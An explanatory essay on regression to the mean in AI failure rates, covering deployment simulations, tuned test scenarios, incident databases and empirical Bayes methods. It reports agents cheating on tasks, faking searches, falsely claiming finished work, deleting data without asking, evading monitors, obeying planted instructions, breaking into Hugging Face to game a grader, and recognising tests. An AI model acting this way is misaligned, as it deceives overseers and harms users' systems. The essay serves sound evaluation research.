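The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample excludes business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data. Williams and colleagues fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, and made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

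#### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues checked whether the simulation could predict if a failure would become more or less common with a new model. They could compare it with the challenging prompts only for disallowed content. In 13 cases the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did in 7 (54%).

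The failure rate on the challenging prompts sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the rate in production. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing on these prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in production fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns.

But three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties. No model failed on the challenging prompts for extremism, so those prompts couldn't indicate a direction, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as an error. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. When small changes are also included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation was still more accurate, but by much less than the gap between 92% and 54% suggests.

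#### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between its forecasts and the production rates across 60 combinations of model and behaviour. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

A high correlation is easier to achieve than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. A forecaster who assumed that nothing would change would also get one. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

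Williams and colleagues tested the simulation against this assumption and found no overall advantage. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66) on a measure that penalises surprising outcomes. They attribute the result partly to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories.

They also point out that the simulation won in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation, because they could identify those categories only after they knew the outcomes, and an assumption of no change is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of them. The same selection works against the simulation in the other nine categories, where it won only three times. The overall result of 11 out of 20 avoids both biases.

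The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's old rate of 11.0 would have been a much better forecast.

Regression to the mean can't explain the error, because nobody had selected the forecast for being low. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations and found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. They calculate that the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect simulation.

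OpenAI has since changed the method, and in July it found no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Given the earlier miss, this result alone is weak evidence that the behaviour has disappeared.

In the forecasts that Williams and colleagues finalised in April, the simulation beat rates estimated from the challenging prompts in 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.006). They later found an error that had weakened the estimates from the prompts, and after they corrected it, the simulation won in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047). Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they say the final result shouldn't count as confirmation of their hypothesis.

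#### Ordinary conversations from another time

A prompt set can be unrepresentative even if nobody chose the prompts for their failures. WildChat is a public collection of conversations that people had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had newer models answer a random sample of 100,000 of them. Forecasts based on these answers were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent conversations. The difference comes from using conversations that no longer match how people use the models, not from regression to the mean.

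Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the errors in the estimates were far larger for six kinds of misbehaviour related to tool use and long tasks. Conversations from 2023 contain little of either. The old conversations still gave useful estimates for ordinary chat, so outside researchers could get a rough idea of failure rates there without OpenAI's private data.

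#### Selection after the simulation

Readers can also introduce selection by picking out the largest forecast changes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared simulations of the old and new models and treated a change as significant if it passed a test at the 10% level, without correcting for the number of tests. With about 20 behaviours, as in the original study, as many as two changes could pass by chance.

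Four changes passed, including a 40% increase in disallowed sexual content and a reduction of about 30% in false claims of finished work. Some of these are probably real, but they got attention because they were large, so the actual changes are likely somewhat smaller.

Simulation also can't replace testing on hard prompts. OpenAI doesn't expect simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million will probably miss it, but a tester who searches for it may find it in an afternoon.

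### Scenarios revised until a model misbehaves

Some of the behaviours that worry safety researchers most, such as sabotage or evading oversight, rarely appear in ordinary conversations. Researchers therefore invent scenarios in which a model is likely to misbehave, and often revise them until a model does. This selects for scenarios that produce failures, and the selection can be much stronger than when researchers pick prompts from a log.

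One scenario in OpenAI's September card tests whether an agent takes instructions from strangers. The agent gets a browsing task but has no internet connection. It can reach only a simulated message board, where posts encourage it to disclose private information or approve access it shouldn't. OpenAI designed the scenario to produce this kind of misbehaviour and revised it repeatedly. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, although both models almost always found the board.

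Revising a scenario can inflate the measured rate through the winner's curse. If a team tested 20 versions, each with a true misbehaviour rate of 40%, in 50 runs each and kept the version with the highest measured rate, that rate would be about 13 percentage points too high on average.

An excess of that size is far too small to explain the difference between 52% and 0%, so Astra does behave better on this scenario. But the result is weak evidence of how often GPT-5.6 Sol would obey strangers in ordinary work, and it may exaggerate how much Astra has improved in general. If OpenAI revised the scenario while watching GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have ended up with a version that exploits that model's particular weaknesses.

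Other results in the same card allow a rough check. The table compares the two models on several constructed tests and on a simulation of ordinary coding work by OpenAI's staff.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions on the message board | 52% | 0% | 100% |
| Attacks a planted target during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Tries to get around a monitor that has blocked a command | 5% | 0% | 100% |
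| Works around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Causes a harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in ordinary coding work | – | – | about 53% |

Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol everywhere, but it improved more on every constructed test than in ordinary coding work. Choosing tests that target an older model's weak spots would produce this pattern. The test with planted targets, for example, followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while working on similar hacking tasks.

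There are other explanations. The tests measure different behaviours, and Astra may have improved most on the ones OpenAI chose to test. The monitor that flags misbehaviour in coding work may raise false alarms. If it raises them equally often for both models, the real reduction in serious misbehaviour is larger than 53%.

OpenAI built the tests involving blocked commands and access warnings after Astra's training had finished, so Astra can't have trained on them, which rules out one reason for a misleadingly good score. The scenarios could still have been selected to focus on things that earlier models were known to do.

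#### Changing the wording

Small changes to a scenario can alter its failure rate by more than chance could plausibly explain. In the simulated office work, the agents at first had no written policy on when to ask the user for approval. When OpenAI added the policy that agents get by default, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0% and Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%. A reader who saw only the results without the policy would think that Sol, the older model, was more than five times as likely as Astra to cause harm, but with the policy it was less than three times as likely.

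Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested wording more systematically, giving 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Each combination was run once, and all 1,518 records were checked for cheating. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs when the instructions contained no warning, for example by searching the internet for published solutions, and in 8.5% when the instructions included a list of forbidden behaviours and a threat of automatic failure.

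Each set of instructions had about 500 runs, so chance error can't explain a fall that large. The fall isn't regression to the mean either, because Kouremetis compared all the models instead of first selecting the ones that cheated most.

The results for individual models are less certain. Four models cheated more after a warning, which Kouremetis calls a backfire effect. But each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so one or two extra cases of cheating could produce an apparent increase. A model that happened to cheat unusually little without the warning would also tend to cheat more in the next set of runs, even if its instructions stayed the same. Fresh runs of those four models would show whether the warnings backfired.

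#### Anecdotes and rankings

A vivid example can be more memorable than these rates. OpenAI's July card describes a user who asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, deleted work on three others without asking, and later admitted that some of it may have been lost. *Lessons from a Chimp* objects that discussion of AI scheming centres on cherry-picked examples, and an episode like this is open to that objection.

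The objection is weaker here because OpenAI also compared rates. It had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same sample of internal coding sessions and found that the newer model more often did things that a reasonable user would strongly object to, though OpenAI says such behaviour remained rare for both models. The anecdote shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can delete the wrong machines, but the comparison is better evidence that it oversteps more often than its predecessor.

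Failure rates from invented scenarios may also help rank models, even when they don't show how often failures occur in ordinary use. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, generates conversations meant to bring out deception, self-preservation and other serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll compared its published scores with how often a judge found any problem in models' answers to 10,000 ordinary WildChat prompts. The two methods put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order.

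Sheahan and Carroll are unsure how to interpret the agreement between the two methods. Both might detect a general tendency that also governs serious misbehaviour. Or Petri's scores might mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. Many of the models also differ in age, and if newer models are better at nearly everything, almost any two tests will rank them similarly.

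### A fixed set of scenarios

A tester can avoid tailoring scenarios to one model by choosing a set in advance and running every model on it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, does this for cheating by agents. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which makes a lower rate from a future model easier to interpret.

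The tasks are meant to be ordinary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The 25 scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

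These two figures are the highest and lowest of 20, so some regression is likely. It should be small if Gray Swan repeats the same scenarios. With at least 125 runs per model, the standard error of the 62.8% is at most about 4 points, while the models differ by up to 62 points. Nearly all of the variation between models must therefore be real, and Gemini 3.8 Flash should stay almost as far above the average on the same scenarios.

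A new set of scenarios could change the figures more, because 25 is a small sample of the situations in which an agent might cheat. In the worst case, where a model either always or never cheats in a given scenario, the standard error of a 62.8% rate is about 10 points. Even then, the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is wide. Models closer together could easily change places. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, but on 25 other scenarios it might do as well as GPT-6.2 Astra.

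Using a fixed set of scenarios makes the comparison between models fairer, but the results don't measure how often models cheat in everyday use. An agent can cheat only when a task offers an opportunity, and nobody knows whether such opportunities are as common in real work as in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios. A 62.8% cheating rate on the tracker could correspond to a much lower rate in a typical office, just as GPT-5.5's 17.8% rate on harassment prompts corresponded to an estimated 0.056% of ordinary turns.

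## Incident counts

A test has a known number of runs, so testers can express its failures as a rate. Incident counts from ordinary use rarely come with a known amount of use, but high counts attract attention much as high failure rates do. When one system, company or month stands out, journalists write about it and somebody introduces a remedy. The next count is usually lower, and crediting the remedy with the whole fall would be the regression fallacy.

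### The gamma-Poisson calculation

Suppose comparable AI systems average 2 incidents a quarter. One system has 8, and its developer adds a safeguard. To judge the safeguard, the developer needs to know how many incidents to expect in the next quarter without it.

The pass/fail formula can't answer this, because it needs the number of runs. The usual alternative assumes that incidents occur independently at a steady rate, so the count follows a Poisson distribution. For incidents, the true rate is the average number per quarter that would result if conditions stayed the same indefinitely. If a system's true rate is λ (lambda), the probability of x incidents in t quarters is proportional to:

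λ^x × e^(−λt)

A gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for values above zero, describes how common each true rate is in the reference population. Its height at λ is proportional to:

λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ)

The mean of this distribution is a / b and its variance is a / b². So b is the mean divided by the variance, and a is the mean times b. If the true rates have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, then b is 1 and a is 2.

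Multiplying the two expressions gives the distribution of true rates among systems that had exactly x incidents in t quarters:

λ^(a + x − 1) × e^(−(b + t)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + t in place of b. Its mean is the number of incidents to expect in the next quarter:

expected incidents per quarter = (a + x) / (b + t)

For the system with 8 incidents in one quarter, the expected count for the next quarter is (2 + 8) / (1 + 1), or 5. Its count should therefore fall by 3 on average, even without a remedy. A system with 32 incidents over four quarters also averages 8 per quarter, but its expected count for the next quarter is (2 + 32) / (1 + 4), or 6.8.

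The formula in effect adds b quarters of average experience to the system's own record. Here b is 1, so the added quarter makes up half of the evidence when the record covers one quarter and a fifth when it covers four.

Under the model, a system with 8 incidents in one quarter has about an 83% chance of having fewer in the next. A developer who then added a safeguard that did nothing would still see incidents fall about five times in six.

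Analysts can estimate the variance of the true rates by subtracting the mean of the counts from their variance, because chance adds a variance equal to the mean. In the example, quarterly counts across all systems would have a variance of 4, of which 2 comes from chance and 2 from real differences between systems. If the counts vary no more than chance predicts, none of a system's excess over the average should remain in later counts.

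This method can understate the expected fall if incidents come in clusters. One software fault may cause ten incidents in a week, which makes chance variation larger than the mean. Subtracting the mean then leaves some chance variation counted as a real difference between systems.

### Road safety as a precedent

Road engineers who alter the junctions with the worst accident records, as in Senn's example, have long faced this problem. Researchers working for the US Federal Highway Administration described the resulting bias in 1991 as one of the most serious problems in accident analysis. The standard correction is the empirical Bayes method, which combines a site's own record with the records of similar sites. Hauer (1990), in *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"*, uses the same gamma-Poisson model, written as a weighted average:

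expected accidents = w × (average for similar sites) + (1 − w) × (accidents at this site)

The weight w is m / (m + v), where m is the average for similar sites and v is the variance of their true rates, both for the same period. For the AI system with 8 incidents, w is 2 / (2 + 2), or 0.5, and the estimate is again 5.

In one of Hauer's examples, a level crossing had 2 accidents in five years, while similar crossings averaged 0.12. Giving that average a weight of 0.81 and the crossing's own count a weight of 0.19 yields an expected 0.48 accidents in five years. If a railway had installed flashing lights because of those 2 accidents, the count should have dropped by about three-quarters even if the lights were useless. Hauer, Harwood and colleagues note in *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method* that the method also gives more precise estimates than two or three years of a site's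 own history.

Hauer also works through the example of a junction in Toronto, which had 5 collisions between left-turning vehicles and those going straight in three years of weekday mornings. A green arrow then gave left-turning traffic its own signal phase, and the following year had no such collisions. The raw rate fell from 1.67 a year to zero.

Similar junctions with the same traffic averaged only 0.24 of these collisions in three years. The empirical Bayes estimate of the junction's earlier rate is therefore 0.31 a year. Traffic had also grown, which raises the expected number for the following year to 0.40. At that rate, the probability of a year without a collision is about two-thirds, so the absence of collisions that year is very weak evidence that the green arrow reduced them. Hauer would draw a conclusion only after pooling data from many such junctions.

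A study of English speed cameras illustrates how large the correction can be. In *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?*, Graham, Naik and colleagues (2019) examined 771 camera sites, which the authorities had chosen mainly for their collision history. Guidelines called for at least 8 injury collisions per kilometre in three years. Without adjustment, the cameras appeared to reduce collisions by about 34%. Matching the sites with similar places that had no camera lowered the estimate to 18%, and fuller statistical adjustment to about 14% or 15%.

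The comparison group for the unadjusted estimate consisted of random points on the road network. Nobody had picked those points for a bad record, so regression to the mean was unlikely to lower their counts. The adjustments also allowed for traffic, speed limits and types of road, so regression to the mean may not explain all of the difference between 34% and 15%.

Choosing a reference population takes judgement. Hauer imagines a driver called Smith, whose expected number of accidents is 0.06 a year based only on the fact that Smith drives in Ontario. Learning that Smith is 22 raises the estimate to 0.08, and learning that Smith is also a man raises it to 0.12. An analyst of chatbot incidents similarly has to choose between, for example, all chatbots and companion chatbots popular with teenagers.

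Few junctions in Toronto had exactly the same traffic as the one in the example, so Hauer predicted collisions from traffic using an equation fitted to 145 junctions. An analyst could do the same for AI systems with different numbers of users, but would need usage data, which companies seldom publish.

### How AI incident databases collect and classify cases

Human editors review the reports in the AI Incident Database, and both people and software then classify them. A report is usually a news article, and several reports may describe one incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents in October 2025. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives a total of 6,173 reports in May 2026.

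Incidents have about 4.4 reports each on average, but the ratio varies by subject. In the data Abraham and colleagues used, 75 incidents with self-driving cars had 565 reports, or 7.5 each, while 296 deepfake incidents had 3.8 each. A count of reports therefore gives extra weight to subjects that interest the press.

A count of incidents depends on how editors divide events into incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. Editors could record the scandal as one incident or as one incident per family. It is also unclear when the harm began and ended, so editors have no obvious month to assign it to. Crashes of one car model are similarly hard to count, because an investigation may group them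 without giving details of each.

The OECD's automated monitor grows much faster than the AI Incident Database. According to Stanford HAI's figures, the monitor added more incidents and hazards in January 2026 than the database recorded incidents for all of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues found that users can download only up to 100 of the monitor's results at a time, which makes it hard for outsiders to check for duplicates.

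MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database by severity, cause, type of risk and legal risk level. It doesn't collect its own cases, so it can't independently confirm a trend in that database. The tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two experts rated 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

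After the pilot, the MIT team planned to reclassify the whole database with a different model and revised instructions. The new figures should be consistent with one another, but severity figures published before the change may not be comparable with those published after it.

### What moves a count besides harm

#### Press attention

Press coverage can raise an incident count even as harm falls. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report every collision, and in those reports Cruise's collisions fell from between 6 and 8 a month to almost none. Abraham and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database's count for self-driving cars was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which they attribute to press coverage. Across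 several years, the correlation between the database's monthly counts and California's was only 0.12.

#### Duplicates and general articles

Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and articles about the problem in general, they were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Most of the nearly tenfold rise came from the way the monitor collects articles.

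#### Legal duties

A new duty to report incidents can raise the count with no change in harm, because people start reporting cases they would previously have kept to themselves. The AI laws passed so far seem unlikely to raise counts in the public databases this way. The EU's AI Act provides for reporting serious incidents to the authorities but doesn't require them to publish the reports. California's law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a few developers of the most advanced models, and neither requires public disclosure of incidents.

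The thresholds can also be very high. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, note that one California threshold is met only if more than 50 people die or are badly hurt, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. For widespread, continuing harms, they propose that regulators monitor rates and act on abnormal changes. If regulators acted whenever a rate passed a limit, they would be selecting unusually high readings, so the next reading would tend to be lower even if their action had no effect.

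#### Reporting delays

Recent months can appear to have few incidents because their reports haven't arrived. Abraham and colleagues found that the average delay between a self-driving car incident and its report was 170 days, so they adjusted the counts for the most recent six months upwards. Someone who introduces a remedy after a bad month and checks the count three months later could mistake missing reports for evidence that the remedy worked.

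#### Exposure

Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could occur. McGregor asks whether a technology is getting safer per mile travelled, which can't be determined from a count of crashes alone. Most AI systems have no measure of use equivalent to miles.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of 1.7, while the number of conversations tripled. The share of conversations that went badly therefore fell from about 60% to 33%.

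The estimate extends OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, and it is uncertain. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for plausible errors, they found only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen. But if the estimate is roughly right, relying on the raw count would lead to the wrong conclusion about whether each conversation is becoming safer.

### A rising total with falling peaks

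Growth in use doesn't stop regression to the mean. Suppose growing use raises every system's true rate by 50% from one quarter to the next. The average system goes from 2 incidents to 3. The system that had 8 incidents had an expected true rate of 5, which growth raises to 7.5, so its count should still fall slightly. Growth would have to reach 60% to cancel the fall.

A regulator could therefore intervene with the system that had the most incidents every quarter and usually see that system's count fall, even while the total across all systems kept rising. Each fall would be real, but it wouldn't be evidence that the intervention worked.

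The OECD monitor's monthly total peaked at 435 in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326. If entries arrived independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation would be about 18, which puts the peak about six standard deviations above the average. Poisson variation can't explain a gap that large, but a burst of news coverage, a real surge in harm or growing use of AI could. Later months should be lower if the cause was temporary, but they may not be if it was growth in use.

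### What a before-and-after claim needs

The first need is a baseline longer than the bad month or quarter that prompted the remedy. In the invented example, incidents are expected to fall by 3 after one bad quarter, but by only 1.2 after four quarters with the same average.

Comparison systems show what would have happened without the remedy. After Edinburgh lowered the speed limit on many streets to 20 mph, collision rates fell by 42% on those streets and by 35% on streets that stayed at 30 mph, according to *Effect of 20 mph speed limits on traffic injuries in Edinburgh, UK*. The difference was 8 percentage points after rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 18. If the treated systems were chosen because of their bad records, the comparison systems need similarly bad records, as the speed-camera study demonstrates.

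The claim also needs a measure of exposure, and a poor one can itself create a trend. Abraham and colleagues credit a TikTok policy of August 2020 with reducing the risk from deepfakes. Yet recorded deepfake incidents averaged 0.2 a month up to June 2020 and 0.3 a month from then until February 2022. Their risk index fell between the same periods because it adjusts for press attention and for the popularity of deepfake software on the website GitHub. Whether risk fell depends on how well the software's popularity there tracks the number of deepfakes people make, which nobody has measured.

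The definition of an incident, the sources, the treatment of duplicates and the method of classification all have to stay the same between periods. If any of them changes, analysts need to recount the earlier period under the new rules.

### Testing a claim about self-driving cars

Abraham and colleagues also report "crisis-recovery cycles" in self-driving car incidents. They say that deaths involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 each set off a rapid rise in incidents, and that the count returned to its baseline within 6 to 12 months. They credit the recovery to pressure on the industry from regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity.

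The baseline covers 128 months, which averaged only 0.62 incidents each and never had more than 4. The variance was 0.75, so subtracting the mean leaves 0.13, or about 17% of the total, for real differences between months. Even if those differences were permanent, a month with 4 incidents should be followed by months that average about 1.2, so the count would fall most of the way back to its baseline even if nobody responded to the incidents.

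A month with at least one incident is labeled "rapid expansion" if the three-month trend is clearly upward, and one more incident in the third month than in the first is enough to count as such a trend. Months like this would occur regularly even if the true rate were steady. The forecasting model that Abraham and colleagues fitted also implies that a jump in the count disappears almost completely within a month. They interpret its forecast as consistent with crisis and recovery, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

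Abraham and colleagues then compared the six months before and after each of 17 events, including crashes, new rules and company decisions. None of the changes was statistically significant, and only 6 went in the expected direction. The count was lower after the Uber death than before it. They suggest that companies reacted too quickly for a rise to show, since Uber suspended testing within nine days. That is possible, but the comparison is too small to test it. An average six months contains about four incidents, so even a halving of the true rate would usually go unnoticed.

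The claim also falls short on the other requirements. The paper doesn't compare against similar systems that had no crisis, only against deepfakes, which are a different kind of harm. The mileage data begin in December 2020, after both deaths. The definition also changes within the paper. The count includes Tesla crashes, but a later part of the analysis excludes them because a human was supervising the car. Under that later definition, there would be no 2016 crisis.

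The published pattern is therefore weak evidence that pressure on the industry reduced incidents, though it doesn't rule that out. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the database can't establish the level of risk without expert knowledge of how companies are using the cars.

California's records are much stronger evidence that Cruise's suspension reduced collisions. At a steady rate of 6 collisions a month, a month with none would have a probability of about 0.25%, so chance can't explain a lasting drop to almost none. Collisions fell because Cruise's cars had stopped driving, so the lower count doesn't show whether the cars had become any safer per mile.

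## How the selection of AI failures differs from trial enrolment

Researchers running a clinical trial control how patients enter it and much of what happens between measurements, but people who report AI failures seldom control either. A failure rate selected for being high still tends to be lower on a re-test, because chance error helped raise the first measurement. But other things often change between the tests, and some of these changes are large enough to hide or reverse the drop.

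### Condition by condition

| Condition | Drug trial | Typical published AI failure | Effect on the expected re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Written down before enrolment | Somebody found the result alarming | Smaller fall if the case stood out for its strangeness rather than its rate |
| Number screened | On record | Unknown | Fall of unknown size |
| Second measurement | The same patient | Often a patched or newer model | Rise or fall unrelated to chance |
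| Control arm | Patients without the drug | None | No way to separate a fix from regression |
| Outside influences | Much the same in both arms | Attackers, publicity, growing use | Possible rise |

A trial that enrols everyone above a written threshold selects on the measured score, so it is bound to include some people whose scores were raised by measurement error. A journalist who writes about an AI agent because it did something bizarre may not have considered how often it does so. If not, the agent's measured rate is no more affected by chance than any other, and there is no reason to expect it to fall when measured again.

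The more attacks researchers screen, the more luck is likely to have inflated the highest figure, but readers usually don't know whether a published attack was the best of 5 or the best of 500.

A tester who keeps a model's weights could, in principle, remeasure the same model more exactly than any doctor can remeasure the same patient. In practice, the second measurement is often of a different model. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI later published encouraging results for Astra, but its *Path to Astra* notes that Astra wasn't involved in the incident. METR believes outside investigators need to run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour themselves, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR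 urges independent root cause investigations*.

The closest equivalent to a control arm is the unpatched model, retested alongside the patched one. CSET similarly suggests including a version of the model without its guardrails in red-teaming.

A model in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* keeps real change separate from chance error:

real change = α + β × (true starting value) + ζ

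Here α (alpha) is a change that everyone shares, β (beta) describes how much the change depends on the starting value, and ζ (zeta) is random variation in how much individuals change. If R is the reliability of the first measurement, it follows that the share of an excess over the average that should remain on a re-test is:

R × (1 + β)

When β is 0, as it should be for untreated patients whose disease is stable, the share is R. Suppose a model's failure rate is 20 points above average and R is 0.5. If the model's true failure rate hasn't changed, 10 points of the excess should remain. If developers work hardest on their worst failures, β is negative, and at −0.8 only 2 points should remain. If the worst failures grow fastest, β is positive, and above 1 the excess should grow.

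### When the rate falls further than regression predicts

#### Patches aimed at the reported case

Regression can lower a rate only towards the average of its reference population, but a targeted repair can take it to zero. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. On the test with a planted target, which OpenAI based on the incident, Astra never attacked the target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about half of the runs. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives 48.2% for Sol rather than the system card's 55.4%.)

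Astra improved less in ordinary coding work. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that milder misbehaviour in such work was almost exactly as common as before. The post calls this consistent with a "whack-a-mole" approach to safety training and hard to explain any other way, but choosing tests that target Sol's weak spots could also produce the pattern. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

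#### Published examples in training data

Once somebody publishes a prompt that makes models fail, the prompt and the right response can end up in later models' training data. A later model may then answer that prompt correctly without having improved on similar ones.

The clearest figures come from ExploitBench, which tests skill rather than safety by measuring whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. Because the models might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI built another version using flaws from the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop in scores.

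#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested. In about half of the runs of the test with the planted target, Astra discussed in its written reasoning how it would be graded. The LessWrong post suggests that Astra may also have recognised the test in other runs without writing it down. This is hard to rule out because OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

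Sol discussed its grading in about 98% of runs and still pursued the target in roughly half, so recognising the test can explain Astra's perfect score only if Astra also responds to that recognition differently from Sol.

In the July incident, thinking about the grader seems to have made behaviour worse. Many agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They wrongly believed the grader would check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to look for a way around the check. Whether thinking about the grader raises or lowers a failure rate therefore depends on what a model expects the grader to reward.

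There is better evidence that Astra's 0% doesn't apply everywhere. According to the LessWrong post, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra took malicious actions in up to 12% of runs in simulated environments where it was unclear whether the agent was allowed to use the internet. This was a different test, not a repeat of the one that produced the 0%.

### When the rate holds or rises

A failure that happens nearly every time involves almost no chance error, so its rate should barely regress on a re-test. Before the break-in, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test that the agents were taking. Some of these tasks are impossible because the flaw that the model is supposed to exploit can't be exploited. A 100% failure rate on an impossible task is extreme, but it should stay at 100% on every honest re-test.

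The same applies to a real weakness that testers found by searching. The search may be highly selective, but it selects for a high true rate as well as for luck. This is why the published jailbreaks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt kept most of their success.

A first test may also underestimate what a model can do. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, with two versions of the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. With OpenAI's software, it scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to none. If the benchmark had measured a dangerous skill, a first test with the standard software would have badly understated the danger.

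Many news reports compared Astra's score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the standard software. Astra scored 62.7% with that software.

Software around a model can also suppress failures. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. That tendency could drop more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. A re-test under those conditions would show a very large drop, none of it due to regression to the mean.

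Incident counts can also rise because more people use AI, even if each use becomes safer, as Mengesha and colleagues estimated for conversations about self-harm. More capable agents may add to the count too. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face as agents become more capable. This is a forecast, but it is a reason not to assume that a quiet month will follow a bad one.

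### Failures that spread

The threshold formula for trials assumes that values are equally spread out at both measurements. Linden also gives a general version without that assumption:

expected fall = (σ₁ − ρσ₂) × λ(z)

σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations at the first and second measurement, ρ is the correlation between the two, and λ(z) is the same selection factor as before. If ρσ₂ is greater than σ₁, the expected fall is negative, so the selected cases should move further from the mean. Since ρ can't exceed 1, this can happen only if the values spread out between the measurements, while cases that started high mostly stay high.

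In Linden's example, the population mean is 50 and the selection threshold is 65. The standard deviation grows from 10 at the first measurement to 20 at the second, and the correlation between the two measurements is 0.9. The selected group averages about 69.4 on the first measurement and should average about 84.9 on the second, further from the population mean. Linden advises examining such a large reversal closely rather than accepting it automatically.

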